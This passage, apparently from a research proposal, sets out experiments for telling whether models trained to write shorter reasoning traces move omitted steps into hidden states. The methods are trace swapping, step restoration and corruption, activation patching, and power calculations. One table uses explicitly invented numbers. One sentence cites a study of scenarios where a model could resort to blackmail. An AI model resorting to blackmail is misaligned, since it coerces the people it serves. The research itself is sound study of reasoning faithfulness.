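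Irrelevant text also doesn't show what the network computes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training but never wrote a valid trace. The paper cautions that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning, but its experiments didn't measure that reasoning. So a model built to internalize steps would need its own patching evidence before it could serve as a reference.

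### The trace exchange

The central test gives each model the other's reasoning. Researchers take the original model's long trace and the trained model's short trace for the same question, and cut each one just before the final answer first appears. They then give both traces to each model as if they were its own reasoning, and have it answer immediately. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

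| Reader and trace | The text suffices | The trained model adds something |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, long trace | 90% | 90% |
| Original model, short trace | 89% | 60% |
| Trained model, long trace | 90% | 91% |
| Trained model, short trace | 90% | 89% |

If the original model answers equally well from the short trace, the text contains everything it needs. If only the trained model can use the short trace, it must be supplying something the text lacks, and researchers should look for that in its hidden states. Testing with the long trace also shows whether the trained model has just become better at answering on demand. If the trained model does better with the long trace than with the short one, compression discarded something useful.

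The exchange detects new abilities, so it can miss internal work that the original model could already do. Suppose training leads a model to stop writing "68" after "17 × 4". If the original model can also do this multiplication internally, it will answer just as well from the shorter text. Training has still moved the step into the hidden states, by teaching the model to rely on an ability it already had.

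Three more comparisons help explain a gap between the readers. Both models should answer without a trace, in case the trained model no longer needs one. The model trained without a penalty should also read the short traces. If it does as well as the penalized model, the ability came from extra training rather than the penalty. The original model should also read a version of the short trace in which another model has expanded any abbreviations without adding results, in case unfamiliar notation is the only obstacle.

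### Earlier exchanges between models

Several groups have exchanged traces, though for other purposes. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones. With complete traces, the weaker models' average accuracy came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic.

Much of the weaker models' success on AIME came from copying the answer in the trace. When they had to answer immediately from part of a trace, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. In nearly half of a sample of 494 such early successes, the partial trace contained only a general approach. A model that can continue reasoning can therefore redo missing work, so the exchange should hide the answer and require an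 immediate response. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of first correct immediate answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the weaker models often knew it already. A comparison with no trace is therefore essential.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used another model to remove stated answers from reasoning traces, then exchanged the traces among five reasoning models. On 100 medical calculations, sharing a trace raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%, although they often agreed on a wrong answer.

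They also compared traces from before and after reinforcement learning, which is closer to the proposed exchange.

| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy, before and after | Other models' accuracy with its traces, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 1.5 billion parameters | 11%, 18% | 30%, 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12%, 45% | 25%, 44% |

The other models averaged 29% with no trace, so the DeepSeek version's traces didn't clearly help them before or after training. Llama's traces did become more useful. But this training had no length penalty, and the reported uncertainties are 3–5 points. The readers also didn't include the model from before training.

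In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), two small models continued from partial traces written by 12 reasoning models. The six models with the shortest traces ranked in the bottom six for how much their traces helped. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh. Concise traces may omit steps that a weak reader needs, and the ranking remained similar after adjusting for length. However, the 12 models differ in much more than brevity. The original version of a trained model is a better choice of reader because the two differ only in their training. It also belongs to the same model family, and *CoT-X* (2025) found that traces transfer better within a family.

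Unfamiliar wording is a concern. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained five copies of each of three small models with reinforcement learning, and five more on reference solutions. Each copy then guessed another copy's answer from part of that other copy's trace, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained with reinforcement learning were worse at guessing each other's answers than copies trained on the solutions. Sullivan and Koller infer that every reinforcement learning run developed its own way of writing. The comparison is a little unfair because the other copies all learned to imitate the same solutions. Still, it suggests another use for repeated training runs. If a second model trained with the same penalty can't read the short trace either, private notation becomes a more likely explanation.

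### Restoring and corrupting steps

The exchange shows whether a short trace is sufficient, but not which parts of it matter. Researchers can test this by restoring deleted steps. For example, if a trace for 17 × 24 omits 340, they can insert "17 × 20 = 340" in one version and an irrelevant sentence of the same length in another. If only the real step raises the trained model's accuracy, training removed a useful step. If the real step helps the original model but not the trained one, the trained model no longer needs the written step.

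They can also corrupt a step that the trace kept. If they change 340 to 350, a model that relies on this number should answer 418. Counting only answers of 418 is better than counting every changed answer, because the altered text may change the answer just by confusing the model.

Long traces often repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting, paraphrasing or blanking out a single step had similar effects on the final answer, and attributed this to redundancy. The test therefore has to corrupt every occurrence of the number. Otherwise, a short trace may look more dependent on its steps only because it doesn't repeat the number.

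Models can also recover from changes to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text into correct traces from nine models. The models usually recovered when they could continue reasoning, although some interventions lengthened their reasoning by more than 200%. The proposed experiment should therefore require an immediate answer in some runs, to test whether the model depends on a step, and let the model continue in others, to test whether it can recover. It should also count the extra tokens.

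A model may restate a deleted step later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by generating new continuations until the deleted idea stayed absent. In their tests, plan statements were hard to remove but had large effects once removed, so a single deletion would have underestimated their importance.

### Patching the missing number

Suppose a model trained to be brief writes only "408" for 17 × 24 and "432" for 18 × 24. If it still multiplies by 20 and by 4 and then adds the results, its hidden states should contain 340 and 68 for the first problem, and 360 and 72 for the second. Researchers could copy the state that seems to hold 360 into the run on 17 × 24, replacing the one that should hold 340. If the model does add the two numbers, it should now answer 360 + 68 = 428.

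This is the answer to neither problem, so the copied state can't simply have contained a finished answer. Patching experiments more often test whether the correct answer is restored, as in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), but a specific new answer is much harder to produce by accident.

Researchers should choose the layer and position using a separate set of questions, because making many attempts per question inflated the recovery rates that Mehrafarin and colleagues reported. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes two useful controls, one that copies in hidden states from a different question's trace and one that copies in random values.

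If patching has no effect, the model may still have calculated internally by another method or spread the number over several positions. This result is informative only if the same patching does have an effect on the model built to internalize its steps.

### Other explanations to exclude

**Unfamiliar text.** Terse rewriting may lower accuracy because the model would never have written the new text. Wang and Reid had a model accept or reject rewritten text one token at a time, according to its own probabilities. It rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites, even when the same model had written them under a different prompt. von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy and removed expressions of doubt. A test could address this problem by sampling the original model many times and selecting naturally short traces with the same plan, as Wang and Reid did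 in another experiment. It could also include rewrites that change the style but keep the length.

Inserted steps have the same problem. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning in about 25% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences sampled from the model. Restored steps should therefore come from the model wherever possible.

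A probe may find a number that the model hardly uses, like the token budget in the experiments by Carlon and colleagues. Probes can suggest where to patch, but patching is still needed to test whether the model uses what they find.

**Selection among unfinished runs.** Late in a trace, few pairs of unfinished runs remain, and those are mostly on hard questions. In the same experiments, only one GPQA question still had such a pair at 16,384 tokens. Researchers should therefore compare runs early and report how many pairs they have lost.

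A model that saw a test question in training may write a memorized answer, such as "408", without multiplying, which looks like internalization. Generating questions with new numbers reduces this risk. Some of these questions should also be larger than the training problems, to catch shortcuts that work only within the range covered in training.

**New knowledge.** Training on mathematics can improve a model in ways unrelated to brevity. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of one Qwen model's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. The model trained without a penalty controls for such gains, including any improvement in answering without a reasoning trace.

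### How many questions?

Suppose two conditions answer the same questions once each, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. A true gap of 3 points then means that 11.5% of questions favor one condition and 8.5% favor the other. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √((d − g²) / n),

where d is the share of questions with different outcomes, g is the gap and n is the number of questions. With d = 0.20, g = 0.03 and 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the gap only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, which requires

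n = 2.8² × (0.20 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,730 questions.

Some of the predictions need more questions. Showing that the original model answers "equally well" from the short trace requires evidence that any difference is small, not just a failure to detect one. If there is no difference, about 1,900 questions give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 3 points in either direction. The full exchange compares one reader's gap with the other's, and detecting a 3-point difference between the two gaps takes about 3,500 questions if they vary independently.

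Running each question several times can reduce the number of questions needed. Carlon and colleagues ran 500 questions eight times each, and one of their intervals implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. At that precision, 500 questions would be enough to detect a 2.5-point gap 80% of the time.

But adding questions or evaluation runs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, accuracy across otherwise identical training runs had a standard deviation of 1–4 points. With five training runs per condition, this adds a standard error of 0.6 to 2.5 points to any comparison between conditions. At the upper end, even a very large test couldn't reliably detect a 3-point gap.

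### Results that would refute each account

Each of these results would count against an account as the main explanation for a particular model and task.

The change is more than a **wording cut** if the trained model writes fewer calculations or leaves out their results. A wording cut is also unlikely if terse rewrites in a familiar style are less accurate than the trained model's own traces of the same length.

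The **earlier stopping** explanation fails if most of the deleted text came before the first answer. It also fails if the trained model is ahead in pairs where both runs are unfinished, at a point early enough that these are nearly all the pairs.

**Step selection** is ruled out if the trained model writes the same calculations in the same order. A shorter list of calculations isn't enough to support it, because the model may still be doing the missing ones in its hidden states. If the original model can't answer from the new steps even after another model has expanded the notation, the steps leave something out.

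**Internalization** is the hardest account to refute, because a network can calculate internally in many ways. The evidence against a newly learned ability would be strong if the original model answered equally well from the short traces, the trained model did no better without a trace than the model trained without a penalty, and patching that worked on the built model had no effect on the trained model. Researchers would also have to patch the original model to check whether it could already calculate the missing results.

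The same experiment would test the claim that **compression keeps what matters**. That claim fails if restoring the deleted steps raises accuracy more than adding irrelevant text of the same length. The case for a content-based penalty in particular fails if both penalties remove the same kinds of text and, at the same length, give equal accuracy on each type of question.
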